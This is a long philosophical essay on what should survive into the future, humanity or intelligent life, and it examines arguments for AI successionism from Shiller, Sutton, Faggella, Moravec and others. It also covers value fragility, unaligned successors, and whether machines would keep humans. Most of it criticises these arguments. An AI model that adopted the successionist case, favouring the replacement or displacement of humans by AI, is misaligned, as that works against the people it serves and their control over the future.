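| A culture or set of values | Survives if enough of it carries over | Ends | Ends | Survives if the uploads keep it up |

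Gradual enhancement is the hardest of these cases, because every generation closely resembles the one before. Rueda (2022) explains in *Genetic enhancement, human extinction, and the best interests of posthumanity* how it could produce a new species. Biologists generally group organisms into species by shared ancestry, similar genomes and the ability to interbreed. Heritable gene edits, perhaps including genes from other animals, could add up over a very long time. Humans and posthumans would become separate species once they could no longer have viable offspring together.

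That criterion works best for two populations living side by side. Suppose instead that everyone enhances their children a little, and that two people can have children together only if fewer than fifty generations of changes separate them. Someone from generation 40 could in principle have children with someone from generation 1 or generation 80, but generations 1 and 80 would be too far apart. The species would have changed, even though no parents ever had a child of a different species.

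A rule against ending the species could compare each generation with its parents, but then it would never forbid anything. If it instead compared each generation with a fixed baseline, it would eventually have to forbid a step no bigger than those it had already allowed. That is awkward, but laws often draw such lines, as speed limits do. A more serious difficulty is that evolution would eventually carry our descendants past any baseline, even without genetic engineering. Rueda quotes the philosopher Allen Buchanan's remark that all species go extinct eventually. Keeping the species unchanged forever might therefore require gene editing.

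Defining survival as an unbroken line of descent avoids the problem, since enhanced children are still children. But this definition protects very little, because the same line runs back through apes to fish and would continue through the victims of the virus. Few people who worry about humanity's future would be satisfied with descendants of just any kind.

Culture and values are closer to what most people want to keep, but they can also disappear by small steps. Suppose each generation keeps a random 95% of the values it inherits and replaces the rest with new ones. Less than half of the original values remain after fourteen generations, and about 0.6% after a hundred, although each generation replaces only 5%. Real values don't fade at a steady rate. People have gone on loving their children through many changes in religion and government. A rule that protects culture would therefore have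 to name the parts that matter, and people would disagree about the list.

Finneron-Burns combines several of these elements, defining humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing. On her account, humanity ends if the virus strikes, if everyone's life becomes wretched, or if machines replace us. Including bodies and reason is understandable, but including flourishing has an odd result. If a tyranny made everyone wretched for a century and then fell, humanity would have gone extinct and come back. It seems better to say that humanity survived but suffered for a century.

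### Staying human or becoming posthuman

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel argues in *How to prevent the coming inhuman future* (The Intrinsic Perspective) that keeping humanity human should be a basic aim, alongside avoiding extinction. He proposes a "Shakespeare Test" of whether a future civilisation still reflects aspects of Shakespeare's work and can appreciate it. If the work no longer meant anything to anyone, he argues, families, lovers and enemies must have changed beyond recognition.

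The test leaves room for descendants with very different values. Hoel describes the plaster casts of the dead at Pompeii, in which mothers shelter their children, and says that a thread connects us to them. The people of Pompeii kept slaves and worshipped other gods, so descendants whose values differ from ours as much as theirs did could still pass.

Hoel gives two reasons for the aim. He thinks being human has moral worth beyond happiness, which is why *Brave New World* describes a dystopia although its citizens are content. He also thinks our ethics stops applying as civilisations become less like ours. We cannot say, for instance, what it would mean to murder a digital mind that can copy itself without limit. This second reason is hard to reconcile with his conclusion, because he calls several inhuman futures horrors, and if we cannot judge them, we cannot know that they are horrors.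 It shows at most that pursuing such futures would be a gamble, which is close to Jonas's point about ignorance.

Hoel also describes how enhancement could go wrong without anyone intending it. Biologists explain the spread of altruistic genes with the inequality *rb > c*, where *b* is the benefit to others, *r* is how closely related they are to the altruist, and *c* is the cost to the altruist. Some add a benefit to the wider group, *Be*, which gives *rb + Be > c*. Suppose a generous disposition costs its owner 3, brings relatives a benefit worth 2 after allowing for relatedness, and brings the group another 2. The trait can spread, because the total benefit of 4 is more than the cost of 3. Parents designing a child may ignore the group benefit, compare 2 with 3, and choose ambition instead. If enough parents do this, everyone's children grow up among ruthless people. Hoel offers no evidence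 that parents would choose this way, and many parents do want kind children, but the mechanism needs only a modest bias repeated over generations.

Bostrom is much more hopeful. Rueda summarises his idea of the posthuman as a life that far exceeds ours in healthy lifespan, intellectual life and happiness. In *Why I Want to Be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (2008), Bostrom argued that some posthuman lives would be very good and that it could be good for us to become posthuman. A person might improve step by step, welcome each improvement and remain the same person, as children do when they grow up. He does not think the species boundary matters in itself, and sees "no reason to suppose" that the biological concept matches what we have reason to value (quoted in Finneron-Burns).

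The comparison with growing up is persuasive for small changes. A longer memory or a better ear for music might help someone appreciate Shakespeare, so Hoel and Bostrom could approve of some of the same futures. But children grow up among adults who can tell them what adulthood is like, and nobody can yet tell us what being posthuman is like. Some losses also appear only across a whole population. Each person might gladly accept a longer life, but Jonas pointed out that if nobody died, people would have to stop having children, and the world would lose newcomers who see it for the first time. A civilisation could postpone that choice for a long time only if it had room to expand beyond Earth.

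Rueda examines the stronger position that humans have a duty to create posthumans. The philosopher Julian Savulescu argues that prospective parents should choose, among the children they could have, the one with the best prospects of a good life. Rueda applies this to humanity as a whole. If we are going to have descendants, and posthumans would have the best lives, then we should aim to have posthuman descendants. He calls this the Principle of the Best Interests of Posthumanity, and notes that human extinction might be in posthumanity's interests. He rejects a full-blown programme of posthuman evolution as ethically flawed.

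It is doubtful that the parents' duty extends to humanity. Rueda notes that it is unclear who would have the duty, since humanity does not make decisions as a couple does. Also, if humanity replaced itself, something that already exists would be lost, which is not the case when parents choose one possible child over another.

### Keeping a thing that could be bettered

G. A. Cohen's conservatism explains why that loss matters. He holds that we care about particular valuable things as well as the total amount of value. A painter who has run out of canvas could scrape off a good picture and paint a slightly better one over it. If only the total amount of beauty in the world matters, she should do it. Cohen would say that she has reason to keep the picture she has.

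He distinguished this from valuing something because of its connection with oneself. Your family has a special reason to keep your grandmother's ring, while even a stranger can see why the painting is worth keeping. An alien historian might think our species worth preserving for what it is, and we might also care about it because it is ours. Finneron-Burns, drawing on the philosopher Bernard Williams, appeals to this kinship to explain why human bodies matter. Kinship is the weaker reason to value humanity because, although we accept that parents may favour their own children within limits, people have also used a feeling of kinship to exclude other humans.

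Cohen's view lets someone resist replacement without claiming that humans are the best possible creatures. But it protects whatever valuable things exist at the time. Once posthumans exist, they too are worth conserving, and a conservative might oppose destroying them to bring humans back. The view also leaves open what should be conserved. A forest can survive the death of every tree now in it, and someone who sees humanity as a culture could likewise regard gradual enhancement as part of its continued life, while someone who sees humanity as a species would regard the same process as a slow loss.

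### Whether survival is enough

People who agree on what should survive may still think that survival alone is not enough. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) treats the expected value of the future as the product of two factors, *S × F*. Surviving (*S*) is the probability that we avoid a near-total loss of value this century. Flourishing (*F*) is the expected value of the future if we do avoid it, as a share of the value of the best feasible future.

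MacAskill illustrates this with figures close to his own views: an 80% chance of survival and a future worth 10% of the best feasible one if we survive. The expected value is then 8% of the best feasible future. Making survival certain would raise it to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making the future as good as possible if we survive would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, which is 36 times as large. Raising *F*, the value of the future if we survive, from 10% to just 12.5% would do as much good as removing all risk to survival.

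In general the ratio between the two gains is

*S(1 − F) / (1 − S)F*

If *S*, the chance that we survive, is 95%, and *F*, the value of the future if we do, is 5% of the best possible, then raising *F* to 100% brings 361 times the gain of making survival certain. At 99% and 1%, the ratio is 9,801. The two gains are equal when *S* and *F* are equal, and if *F* were 90% and *S* 80%, making survival certain would bring more than twice the gain of raising *F* to 100%. The case for focusing on *F* therefore depends on the claim that survival alone would leave us far short of the best future, which MacAskill defends in companion essays.

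The calculation assumes that failing to survive leaves a future worth roughly nothing, and that we can change one factor without changing the other. MacAskill doubts the second assumption in one respect. A world that barely escapes extinction is probably badly coordinated, so its future is likely to be worse than average. If such worlds achieved only 5% of the best future's value, making survival certain would add 1%, half as much as before. The figures also measure only how large each problem is, not how much anyone can do about it. Because MacAskill thinks improving flourishing is probably harder, he claims only that flourishing and survival deserve similar priority.

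MacAskill allows for moral considerations other than maximising expected value, such as special obligations to people alive now, and says that these generally favour survival. This matters if survival is to be a constraint. Suppose a transition would double *F* from 10% to 20% but cut the chance of survival from 80% to 50%. Expected value would rise from 8% to 10%, so someone who considered only expected value would accept the transition. Someone who treats survival as a veto would refuse it, and someone who gives survival a heavy weight might refuse it too.

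MacAskill's definition of surviving also makes his model differ from the views of Cohen and Finneron-Burns. He names extinction as an example of failing to survive, but *S* measures the chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value. If thriving machines replaced us and their lives were as valuable as ours, much of the value would remain, and the outcome could count as survival in the model. Finneron-Burns would still say that humanity had gone extinct, and Cohen's view would give us a reason to regret it.

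## Preserving intelligent life when the successor is not human

When the last human in the mind-copying story dies, humanity has not survived but intelligent life has, because billions of copies are still thinking. Protecting either one usually requires the same precautions. A plague that killed every human today would also leave nothing on Earth able to run a civilisation. The two goals diverge once something else could run one in our place. A rule that protects intelligent life permits humanity to end as long as a capable successor continues, and someone who wants intelligent life to go as well as possible may even think that humanity should end.

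### Shiller's argument for replacement

Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), argues for exactly that. His argument runs as follows.

1. We will be able to build artificial minds that match natural ones in every way that matters morally, consciousness included.
2. We could build them without the worst human defects, such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing can satisfy.
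3. If a fairly small sacrifice on our part would make later generations much better off, we ought to make it, even if our choice changes who they will be.
4. The land, energy and effort that now sustain humans could sustain artificial minds with much better lives.
5. Humanity could come to an end gently, through smaller and smaller generations, without anyone dying early.

So once such minds are possible, we should engineer our own extinction and leave the world's resources to them.

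Shiller assumes the first two premises and argues mainly for the third, which he calls the Future Beneficence Principle. He starts from a principle few people reject: we should not benefit ourselves when doing so harms later generations far more. It is wrong, for example, to go on heating the planet for our own profit. Yet a different climate policy would lead different people to meet and have different children, so the victims would not have existed without the pollution. The wrong must therefore lie in choosing a future with less well-being over one with more, since the pollution leaves no particular victim worse off than they would have been. Shiller sees no good way to condemn choosing the worse future without also recommending the better one.

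He adds that most policies with large effects on the far future do both harm and good, so if only the harms counted, we could hardly do anything. Benefits must therefore count for something, but they might still count for less than harms. Suppose a benefit has a quarter of the weight of an equal harm. If a policy brings later people 100 units of benefit and 10 of harm, the benefit counts as 25 and still outweighs the harm. Giving benefits less weight does not defeat Shiller's argument, since the benefits he has in mind are enormous, but it makes present people's losses count for more in comparison.

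He does not want anyone to commit suicide, to be forced into the change, or to be prevented from having children they want. He thinks the last generation need not be lonely, since their artificial offspring would keep them company. He claims that replacing ourselves would be "the good and decent thing" to do, but leaves open whether refusing would be wrong.

These concessions make the fifth premise harder to satisfy than it looks, because voluntary extinction requires almost everyone to take part. If 1% of people kept having three children per couple, and their descendants did the same, the group would grow by half each generation and outnumber the original population within twelve generations. Preventing that would take either coercion, which Shiller rules out, or an extraordinarily successful persuasion campaign.

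The premises also don't establish the conclusion. One objection to Shiller is that humans add to the diversity of the world, as pandas and blue whales do. He replies that artificial minds could be far more varied than we are, and that we could still keep a token number of humans in small communities. Suppose Earth can support either 10 billion humans with a well-being of 5 each or 20 billion artificial minds with a well-being of 10 each, for totals of 50 billion and 200 billion. Keeping 100 million humans would use 1% of the resources and lower the second total to 198.5 billion, a loss of 0.75%. If the premises are true, they give a strong reason to devote most resources to artificial minds but hardly any reason to let humanity end. Anyone who shares even a little of Cohen's reluctance to destroy valuable things that already exist would accept that loss.

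Shiller answers two other objections. The first is that imperfection gives human life its depth. He accepts that overcoming obstacles makes a life better, but thinks it very unlikely that we happen to have the ideal amount of misery, and says designers could give artificial minds whatever obstacles would benefit them. The second is that we could cure our own defects. He expects building new minds to be easier than repairing ours, and says even perfected humans would need farmland and a lot of space. This second reply depends on forecasts about technology. If medicine advanced faster than he expects, most of the reason for replacement would disappear.

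In a footnote, Shiller says that a stronger thesis is about as plausible, namely that we should also eradicate all animal life on Earth, which would end the suffering of wild animals. Many readers will take this as a sign that the argument went wrong earlier. Shiller says that sceptics can treat the whole argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions, and he suggests three: that we can make artificial minds and know that we have, that nothing in us is irreplaceable, and that we owe much to future generations. He thinks it very reasonable to doubt that we could ever know we had made artificial minds.

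### What other successionists ask of a successor

AI successionism is the usual name for the view that AI should inherit the world even if humans die out. Its defenders disagree about what that AI must be like.

Hans Moravec, the roboticist who wrote *Mind Children* (1988), requires that successors descend from humanity. He expected machines to inherit human culture and knowledge and carry them further than human bodies could. Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025) quotes his description of future machines as "ourselves in more potent form". The comparison with children is appealing because most parents are content for their children to outlive and outdo them. But an engineer cannot take for granted that a machine feels things, the way a parent can with a child.

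Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, relies on the same comparison but asks more of the successor. He draws on Scheffler's idea that our lives get some of their meaning from the people who will live after us, and argues that artificial offspring could fill that role. To do so, they would need to lead lives recognisably like human ones, so intelligence alone would not be enough.

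Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the method of training machines by reward), asks for less, requiring only that successors have superior intelligence and a decent upbringing. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that succession is inevitable because no single authority speaks for humanity, researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works, they will not stop at the human level, and over time the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power. Sutton includes augmented humans among the possible successors. He thinks we should treat AIs as we treat children, whom we guide and teach and who then, as Kulveit quotes him, "grow into their own beings".

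Even if all four of Sutton's reasons are true, they do not show that succession would be good. Death has so far been inevitable too, but doctors still try to postpone it. People could also make the first reason untrue by agreeing on limits.

Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI research and media company, demands much more of a successor. He defines a "worthy successor" as a posthuman intelligence so capable and morally valuable that you would gladly have it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. It must be conscious and able to keep developing new powers and new kinds of value without limit. Kulveit quotes him as placing its moral standing "above man as man is above rodents". Faggella opposes racing to build just any superintelligence, since most possible ones would be unworthy. But his two criteria do not include kindness, so a worthy successor might treat us as we treat rodents.

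Elon Musk appeared to join this group on 5 October 2026, when he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". (A bootloader is the program that starts a computer and hands control to the operating system.) He had used the same metaphor as a warning in August 2014, in a tweet that opens Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*. He hoped then that humans were not just "the biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, collected the reactions to the 2026 post. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it terrifying and took Musk to be ready to replace humans with machines, and the psychologist Geoffrey Miller thought it made Musk's endgame clear.

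The post is one sentence long and does not mention what should happen to humans afterwards. Musk's earlier conduct counts against Marcus and Miller's reading of it. Torres (2026), in *The Profoundly Dangerous Intersection of AI Welfare and Utilitarian Ethics*, recalls that Musk fired an employee of his company xAI who had written that we should build a worthy successor and accept our fate if it destroyed us. Torres nevertheless thinks Musk now seems to share the employee's view, and quotes Marcus's remark that "bootloaders exist to be replaced". In a December interview with Tablet magazine, which appeared in edited Chinese translation as 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), Musk said that humans should remain as a backstop because nobody yet knows how robust digital intelligence is, while humans have shown they can cope with conditions on Earth. That reason would no longer hold if the machines proved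 robust. But he also said that the future he likes best is the one in Iain Banks's Culture novels, in which superintelligent machines look after humans and help them flourish.

| View | What the successor must have | Would an unconscious machine economy qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Shiller | Consciousness, and a much better life than a human's | No |
| Moravec | Descent from us | Possibly, since descent does not require feeling |
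| Danaher | A human-like life | No, if such a life includes experience |
| Sutton | Superior intelligence and a good upbringing | Possibly |
| Faggella | Consciousness and ever-growing powers | No |
| Musk's post, read literally | Superintelligence that spreads through space | Yes |

### Intelligence, consciousness, welfare and good values

In the phrase "intelligent life", "intelligent" means skilled at solving problems and reaching goals across many kinds of situation. It does not also mean conscious, faring well or having good values. A creature is conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature, such as seeing red or feeling cold. Its welfare is how well or badly its life goes for it. Whether its values are good depends on what it cares about and how it treats others. We tend to treat these four things as one because the intelligent beings we know best are humans, who are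 all conscious, mostly glad to be alive and on the whole fairly decent.

A being can have some of intelligence, consciousness, welfare and good moral character without having the others. A mouse is probably conscious, but it cannot do algebra. A prisoner under torture is intelligent and conscious but has a terrible life. The guard who enjoys torturing him may be intelligent and conscious and have a high level of welfare, but he is cruel.

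In the fourth test future, a productive machine economy has no consciousness. Its machines might prove theorems, mine asteroids and design better machines for a billion years, and the whole period would count as a success under a rule to preserve intelligence. Yet nobody would be there to enjoy or benefit from any of it. Some philosophers think that knowledge or beauty has value even if no one is aware of it, and they may find a little worth in this future. For anyone who thinks that value depends on experience, it is worth no more than a dead planet. This future could also come about without engineers planning it, because competition could remove consciousness from machines that once had it.

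The future with conscious machines and no humans is harder to judge, because conscious lives can go well or badly. A rule to preserve intelligent life would permit both. The machines might be wiser and happier than we are. They might instead live in constant fear because fear makes them work faster, which would be worse than the unconscious economy. Or the ruling machines might be delighted with their lives while keeping a larger number of weaker minds in misery.

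The obvious fix is to protect flourishing conscious life instead of intelligence, but it is hard to tell whether a successor is conscious and flourishing. A machine that has learned from human writing can describe joy fluently whether or not it feels any, so the third and fourth futures could look the same from outside.

If unconscious machines have no well-being, then on the earlier figures replacement has the higher expected well-being whenever the chance that the machines are conscious is above 25%. At a chance of 50%, its expected well-being is 100 billion, against 50 billion for a human world. A planner who cared only about the expected total would choose replacement despite an even chance that nobody in the resulting world would be conscious. Dividing the planet equally between humans and machines would have an expected well-being of 75 billion and would guarantee at least 25 billion.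 Waiting would be better still if a science of consciousness might settle the question, because a delay of a few centuries would sacrifice little when the future could last for millions of years.

### Whether intelligence helps life to last

In the August paper *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) questions an assumption often made by people who want to preserve intelligent life, that intelligence is good at preserving itself. He separates three kinds of value a trait might have: survival value (how far it helps a species persist), instrumental value (its usefulness for other ends) and intrinsic or moral value. His main claim is that nobody has shown general intelligence to have survival value on evolutionary timescales, and that its survival value may turn out to be negative.

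Horseshoe crabs have lasted more than 450 million years with little change in form, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed, and cyanobacteria have lasted at least 2.7 billion years. Neither has anything like general intelligence. Klotz also cites research on living animals. Birds with relatively large brains die at lower rates in the wild, which suggests that large brains help individuals survive. But larger-brained mammals face a higher risk of extinction as species, because big brains go with long pregnancies, late weaning and small litters. Clever animals don't seem to have fared better in mass extinctions either. When an asteroid struck 66 million years ago, the survivors tended to be small, to eat many kinds of food, and to burrow or live in water.

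Klotz argues that general intelligence is the only biological strategy that threatens the existence of the species that has it. He calls this the existential risk paradox. Humans needed about 290,000 years to develop agriculture and only 10,000 more to develop nuclear weapons. The ability to change the world grows faster than the ability to foresee the results, and Klotz expects artificial general intelligence to have the same weakness even if its makers give it good aims.

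Klotz's comparison with horseshoe crabs is unfair. He compares one species, ours, with a group of related species, most of which have died out. The line of ancestors that leads to a living human is exactly as old as the line that leads to a living crab. He also selects the unintelligent lineages that lasted longest and ignores the far greater number that disappeared. A single generally intelligent species, observed for 300,000 years, is too little evidence for any firm conclusion, as Klotz acknowledges. The paradox may also have exceptions, since some geologists think that oxygen released by early cyanobacteria caused a severe ice age, which would have endangered the cyanobacteria along with everything else.

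The mass extinctions are weaker evidence than they seem, because no animal alive at the time could have foreseen or deflected an asteroid. Klotz accepts this but replies that the protective power of a higher intelligence is so far speculative. Its power to destroy itself is also speculative, since humanity has survived so far. Over the very long run, intelligence also has an advantage over other forms of life, because only a civilisation could take life beyond Earth.

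The paper is more persuasive about successors. Klotz gives a reason to doubt that replacing humans with hardier machines would keep intelligence going for good. If the danger comes from great power combined with limited foresight, a more powerful successor might face more danger, and with humans gone there would be nobody to fall back on. He proposes that people who want to build general intelligence should have to show that the risks are manageable.

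Klotz values persistence, but he also values the understanding, beauty and moral reasoning that intelligence makes possible, whether or not intelligence helps life survive. If only persistence mattered, we should protect cyanobacteria rather than intelligent life.

### Siding with one's own kind

Musk says he fell out with Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, at a birthday party in the Napa Valley. By his account in the 虎嗅网 interview, he said that humans must still exist in the future alongside any machine consciousness. Page called him a speciesist, and Musk asked Page which team he was on.

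Speciesism, a word modelled on "racism", is the practice of giving some creatures less consideration merely because of their species. Shiller says that attachment to our own existence is understandable, but that such attachments are known to bias us in favour of our own sex, race or species, and that a fair judge would try to put them aside.

In "The Human Prejudice" (2006), the philosopher Bernard Williams rejected the comparison between favoring humans and racism. He agreed that humans have no special importance from the point of view of the universe, because he did not think the universe has a point of view. But he argued that humans are important to us, and that ethics is something we do. He also saw a difference in how people justify the two preferences. When racists have to defend themselves, they rarely offer "he's white" as a complete justification. They usually add that the other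 group is stupid or dangerous, which evidence can refute. Williams thought "She's a human being" works as a reason without any such addition.

Williams imagined that aliens wiser and fairer than we are arrive on Earth and conclude, after careful study, that the world would be better without us. Some humans might find their reasoning impeccable and help them. Williams thought the right question for these people was "Which side are you on?", which is nearly what Musk asked Page.

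Nationalists have also appealed to loyalty to silence people who objected to atrocities, so loyalty, like kinship, is a reason only within limits. A father may spend his own money on his daughter's education, but he may not steal from another child to fund it. While conscious machines do not exist, refusing to create them takes nothing from anyone. If they already existed and had good lives, destroying them to make room for humans would need a much better defence than loyalty.

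In "Why I am not a successionist" (2025), the AI researcher Nina Panickssery opposes replacing humans because she prefers her own kind, as people prefer their own families. She agrees that a definition of moral value that made biological humans essential would be hard to justify. But she would not have her relatives sterilised so that smarter, kinder and happier people could replace them, and she does not think she needs a theory of value to explain why. She can accept gradual improvement if each generation produces and endorses the next, as happened when apelike ancestors gave rise to us. She would see it differently if those ancestors had kept llamas that became clever and virtuous, peacefully sterilised their keepers and inherited the planet.

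Panickssery does not claim that humans are the best possible creatures, so Shiller's evidence that artificial minds would have better lives does not count against her view. But a preference gives reasons only to the people who have it, so hers gives Page no reason to change his mind, and it would give the uploaded minds in the mind-copying story no reason to bring humans back. Partiality also does not always favour humans. Moravec and Danaher describe artificial minds as our children, and if people came to love them as children, partiality would support the successor. Whether that love would be a mistake depends on what the machines were really like, including whether they were conscious.

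### How much of our values a successor must share

A successor that is conscious and enjoys its life might still fill the universe with things we would find worthless. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped found the field of AI safety, argued in "Value is Fragile" (2009) that a future would contain almost nothing of worth unless the minds that shaped it had inherited human values in detail.

He removes one human value at a time and argues that each loss would take away nearly all of the future's worth, even if every other value survived. A mind that shared all our values except our dislike of monotony might find the single best experience and repeat it until the stars burn out. Another might want all the feelings that humans enjoy without caring whether they correspond to anything, so it would feel the thrill of discovery over and over without discovering anything. A third might value everything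 we do except subjective experience. It would make real discoveries, but nobody would be there to enjoy them, as in the unconscious machine economy.

These examples show that some losses would be ruinous, but not that most would be. It would be sad if a successor had no sense of humour or no interest in music, but its world could still contain friendship and curiosity. Yudkowsky accepted that losing some values would not wreck the future, but held that losing any one of several others would. His examples also assume a mind that pursues its goals to the extreme and has enough power to reshape everything. If many minds with different values shared the future, a value missing from one of them would do less damage.

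Paul Christiano, another researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), took a more hopeful view in "When is unaligned AI morally valuable?" (2018). He asked which unaligned AIs (those that do not share our aims) would be good successors, meaning that it would be reasonable to hand over the universe to them. He separated this from the question of which AIs deserve moral concern. A dog deserves moral concern, for example, but that does not make it fit to govern. Likewise, people who argue that machines should inherit the Earth need to show more than that machines can suffer.

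Christiano thought that some AIs with aims unlike ours might qualify as successors. Most people would see some value in a distant, independently evolved alien civilisation, even if its members cared about different things. So he imagined simulating a world in which intelligent life evolves, then letting the resulting civilisation take over if it would have been equally generous to others in our position. This condition favours civilisations that treat minds unlike their own decently, without requiring them to like the same things we do.

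How much you should worry about fragility depends on how you judge those aliens. If their civilisation would be worthless by our standards, ours is presumably worthless by theirs, and neither has a reason to give way to the other. If theirs would be worth, say, half as much as ours, then a good future does not require human values in full detail. I suspect most readers would see considerable value in the aliens' civilisation, provided that the aliens felt things and cared about one another. That supports Christiano's view in principle, but it is little reason to trust any particular machine. Aliens who evolved in groups would probably have needed to cooperate, while a machine's values depend on how its makers trained it. Christiano did not claim to know which AIs would qualify, and he wanted people to study the question before anyone acted on an answer.

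A sufficiently intelligent successor might discover what is good without having inherited our values, as a moral realist might hope. But it could also work out what morality requires and not care, as some clever criminals seem to do.

### Who supports replacement, and why

Few people call themselves successionists, but Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, argues that the label hides a wider group. Successionists want new machines, built from scratch, to displace us. Many others in Silicon Valley object because they want the posthumans to be transformed versions of themselves, with enhanced bodies or uploaded minds. Torres considers both groups "pro-extinctionist" and names the chief executives Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, along with Yudkowsky, as examples of the second.

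Torres acknowledges that someone could want posthumans to exist without wanting humans to disappear, and calls this the coexistence view. But Torres thinks coexistence is hopeless in practice. Once posthumans ran everything, ordinary humans would be useless to them but would still use land and energy, so posthumans would have no reason to keep us.

The first part of this seems right. A newspaper reader who learned only about successionists would miss the people who hope to become the altered descendants of the second test future, and a rule to protect the human species would have to deal with both groups. The second part is a prediction, and people who reject it do not support the predicted outcome. Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never say in public that our species should die out. Amodei wrote that AI might make it possible to extend lifespans and modify human biology, and that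 uploading carries risks. Powerful beings' values determine whether they keep weaker ones who are no use to them. Humans have exterminated some species and set aside national parks for others. Critics can fairly tell people who favour coexistence that they need a plan for securing it, but lacking one would not make them supporters of extinction.

Kulveit, who works on AI safety, asks why successionism spreads and leaves aside whether it is true. In Kulveit's account, people who build powerful AI usually know the arguments that it could end in catastrophe, but they also want to think of themselves as good. The prospect of becoming obsolete is also sad, and people dislike being on the losing side of history. A story in which AI is our rightful heir removes all this discomfort by presenting the builders as heroes and human obsolescence as progress. Kulveit expects such stories to spread because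 they bring relief, even if they are false.

Even if this account correctly explains why people hold successionist views, those views could still be true. One commenter objected that it was bad form to psychologise opponents before answering them, and that someone could write much the same essay about the appeal of AI safety. Kulveit accepted that several different examples would have been better than one. If the account is correct, though, successionism's popularity among AI developers is poor evidence that it is true, because it would be popular with them either way. No one has tested the account. A survey could begin to do so by checking whether successionism is more common among people who build AI than among people who know as much about AI but do other work.

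Kulveit thinks successionism is false and dangerous, and gives reasons in an appendix. One is that its defenders often show that some kind of succession, in some possible future, would plausibly be good, and then go on as if they had shown that the kind we are likely to get if nobody prevents it would be good. The second claim does not follow from the first. Shiller's argument is open to this complaint because he assumes that we can choose our successors' traits, and companies racing to build the first superintelligence may have little control over those traits.

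Kulveit also argues that most people want their children to inherit the future, so replacement would in practice happen by force or trickery. Another of Kulveit's arguments is that humans alive today have no right to choose extinction for all the humans who might come later. If so, they may also have no right to forbid all later humans from ever choosing a successor.

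## What authority present values have over later minds

The people at the start of the mind-copying story expect its ending to be a disaster, but the minds at the end are content with it. A ban on copying would put the judgement of people who have never lived as uploads above that of minds who have, but if copying is allowed, the verdict is left to minds that exist only because nobody banned it. Both groups judge by their own values, and either can fairly ask why the other's values should decide.

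### Judging by the values we have

A simple defence of present values is that present people have no others to judge by. Anyone deciding whether to allow a transition needs a standard, and she will pick one she accepts. This is true even if she defers to later minds, because she would do so only on the basis of values she already holds, such as humility or respect for their greater knowledge.

For a moral realist, this is a point about evidence. We can approach moral truth only through our present moral beliefs, which may be false, just as astronomers can study the stars only with the telescopes they have. For an anti-realist, the point is more fundamental, because there is no moral truth independent of people's attitudes for those attitudes to match. In *Otherness and control in the age of AGI* (2024), a series of essays on how agents with different values should treat one another, the philosopher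 Joe Carlsmith writes that on an anti-realist view we must ourselves be "the final compass of the open sea".

Carlsmith considers a puzzle about people who can rewrite their own values. If they consult their love of joy about whether to go on loving joy, they seem to be relying on the very value in question. Carlsmith thinks they can still answer the question. They can refuse to make themselves love rocks and suffering instead, because doing so would lead them to create a world with more suffering and less joy, which they do not want. Their values can guide them today even if they could change those values tomorrow, just as people can talk sensibly about dogs now even though they could redefine the word "dog".

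So present people may act on their values even if anti-realism is true, but this does not make those values final. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) describes Giang, who values seriousness in everything from novels to conversation. But Giang would like to value it slightly less, so he is thinking of spending more time with his friend Gail, whose attitudes he expects to pick up. By his own standards, he should change what he values. A society that cares more about honest debate than about any conclusion it has reached is in a similar position.

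Anyone can use this defence, including later minds, who can also judge only by their own values. If having certain values entitled present people to bind their successors, it would also entitle those successors to discard the rule as soon as they could. The defence explains why present people act as they do, but it gives later minds no reason to obey.

Carlsmith's *An even deeper atheism* examines what Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile would imply about other humans if taken to an extreme. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, while negative utilitarians want only to reduce suffering. They agree about most everyday cases, but with unlimited power the former would fill the universe with bliss and the latter might prefer to empty it. If small differences matter that much, each of us should distrust everyone else's values, and even our own values next year, since we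 may have read a book or fallen in love by then. Carlsmith offers this as a warning and says that it is not Yudkowsky's view. Most people trust their neighbours and their older selves with a good deal, so they already accept that the future can go well under values somewhat different from their own.

### Whether wiser minds would know better

Moral realism gives us a reason to defer to later minds that anti-realism does not. If moral claims are true or false regardless of what anyone values, later minds may understand morality better than we do, just as doctors today understand medicine better than doctors did in 1600. Requiring in 1600 that all later doctors bleed their patients would have been a mistake. But the comparison holds only if more intelligent minds are better at finding moral truth.

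Carlsmith's "Deep atheism and AI risk" examines the form of moral realism that places moral truths outside the natural world. On one version, those truths have no effect on anything in nature, including brains. Our moral intuitions would then come from evolution, uninfluenced by moral truth, and we would have no more reason to trust them than a machine whose only goal is making paperclips would have to trust its own. Greater intelligence would not help, because moral truths would have no effects for it to detect.

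On another version, minds can somehow discover moral truth by reasoning, so intelligence helps them find it. This implies that sufficiently intelligent aliens and machines should agree with us about morality, as we expect them to agree about arithmetic, or at least agree with what we would think if we were more intelligent. Agreement from a machine that learned from human writing would be weak support for this version, since the machine could have picked up our moral opinions from that writing.

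A mind might also know what is right and not care. Carlsmith notes that people often accept an argument for giving money to charity and then give nothing. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that moral truths exist, a 50% chance that a cleverer mind would find them if they exist, and a 50% chance that it would act on them if it found them. That person should put the chance that a successor will do right because it is clever at only 15%.

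Oxford University Press's *What might superintelligences value?* (2015) describes an old dispute between followers of David Hume, who thought that reason serves our desires, and followers of Immanuel Kant, who on this account expect the desires of rational beings to converge. One reader objected that Hume also allowed knowledge to change desires, since someone who wants a glass of gin will not want to drink it after learning that it is petrol. The reader is right, but the desire to drink what is in the glass depends on a desire for gin, and the disagreement that matters here is about ultimate aims.

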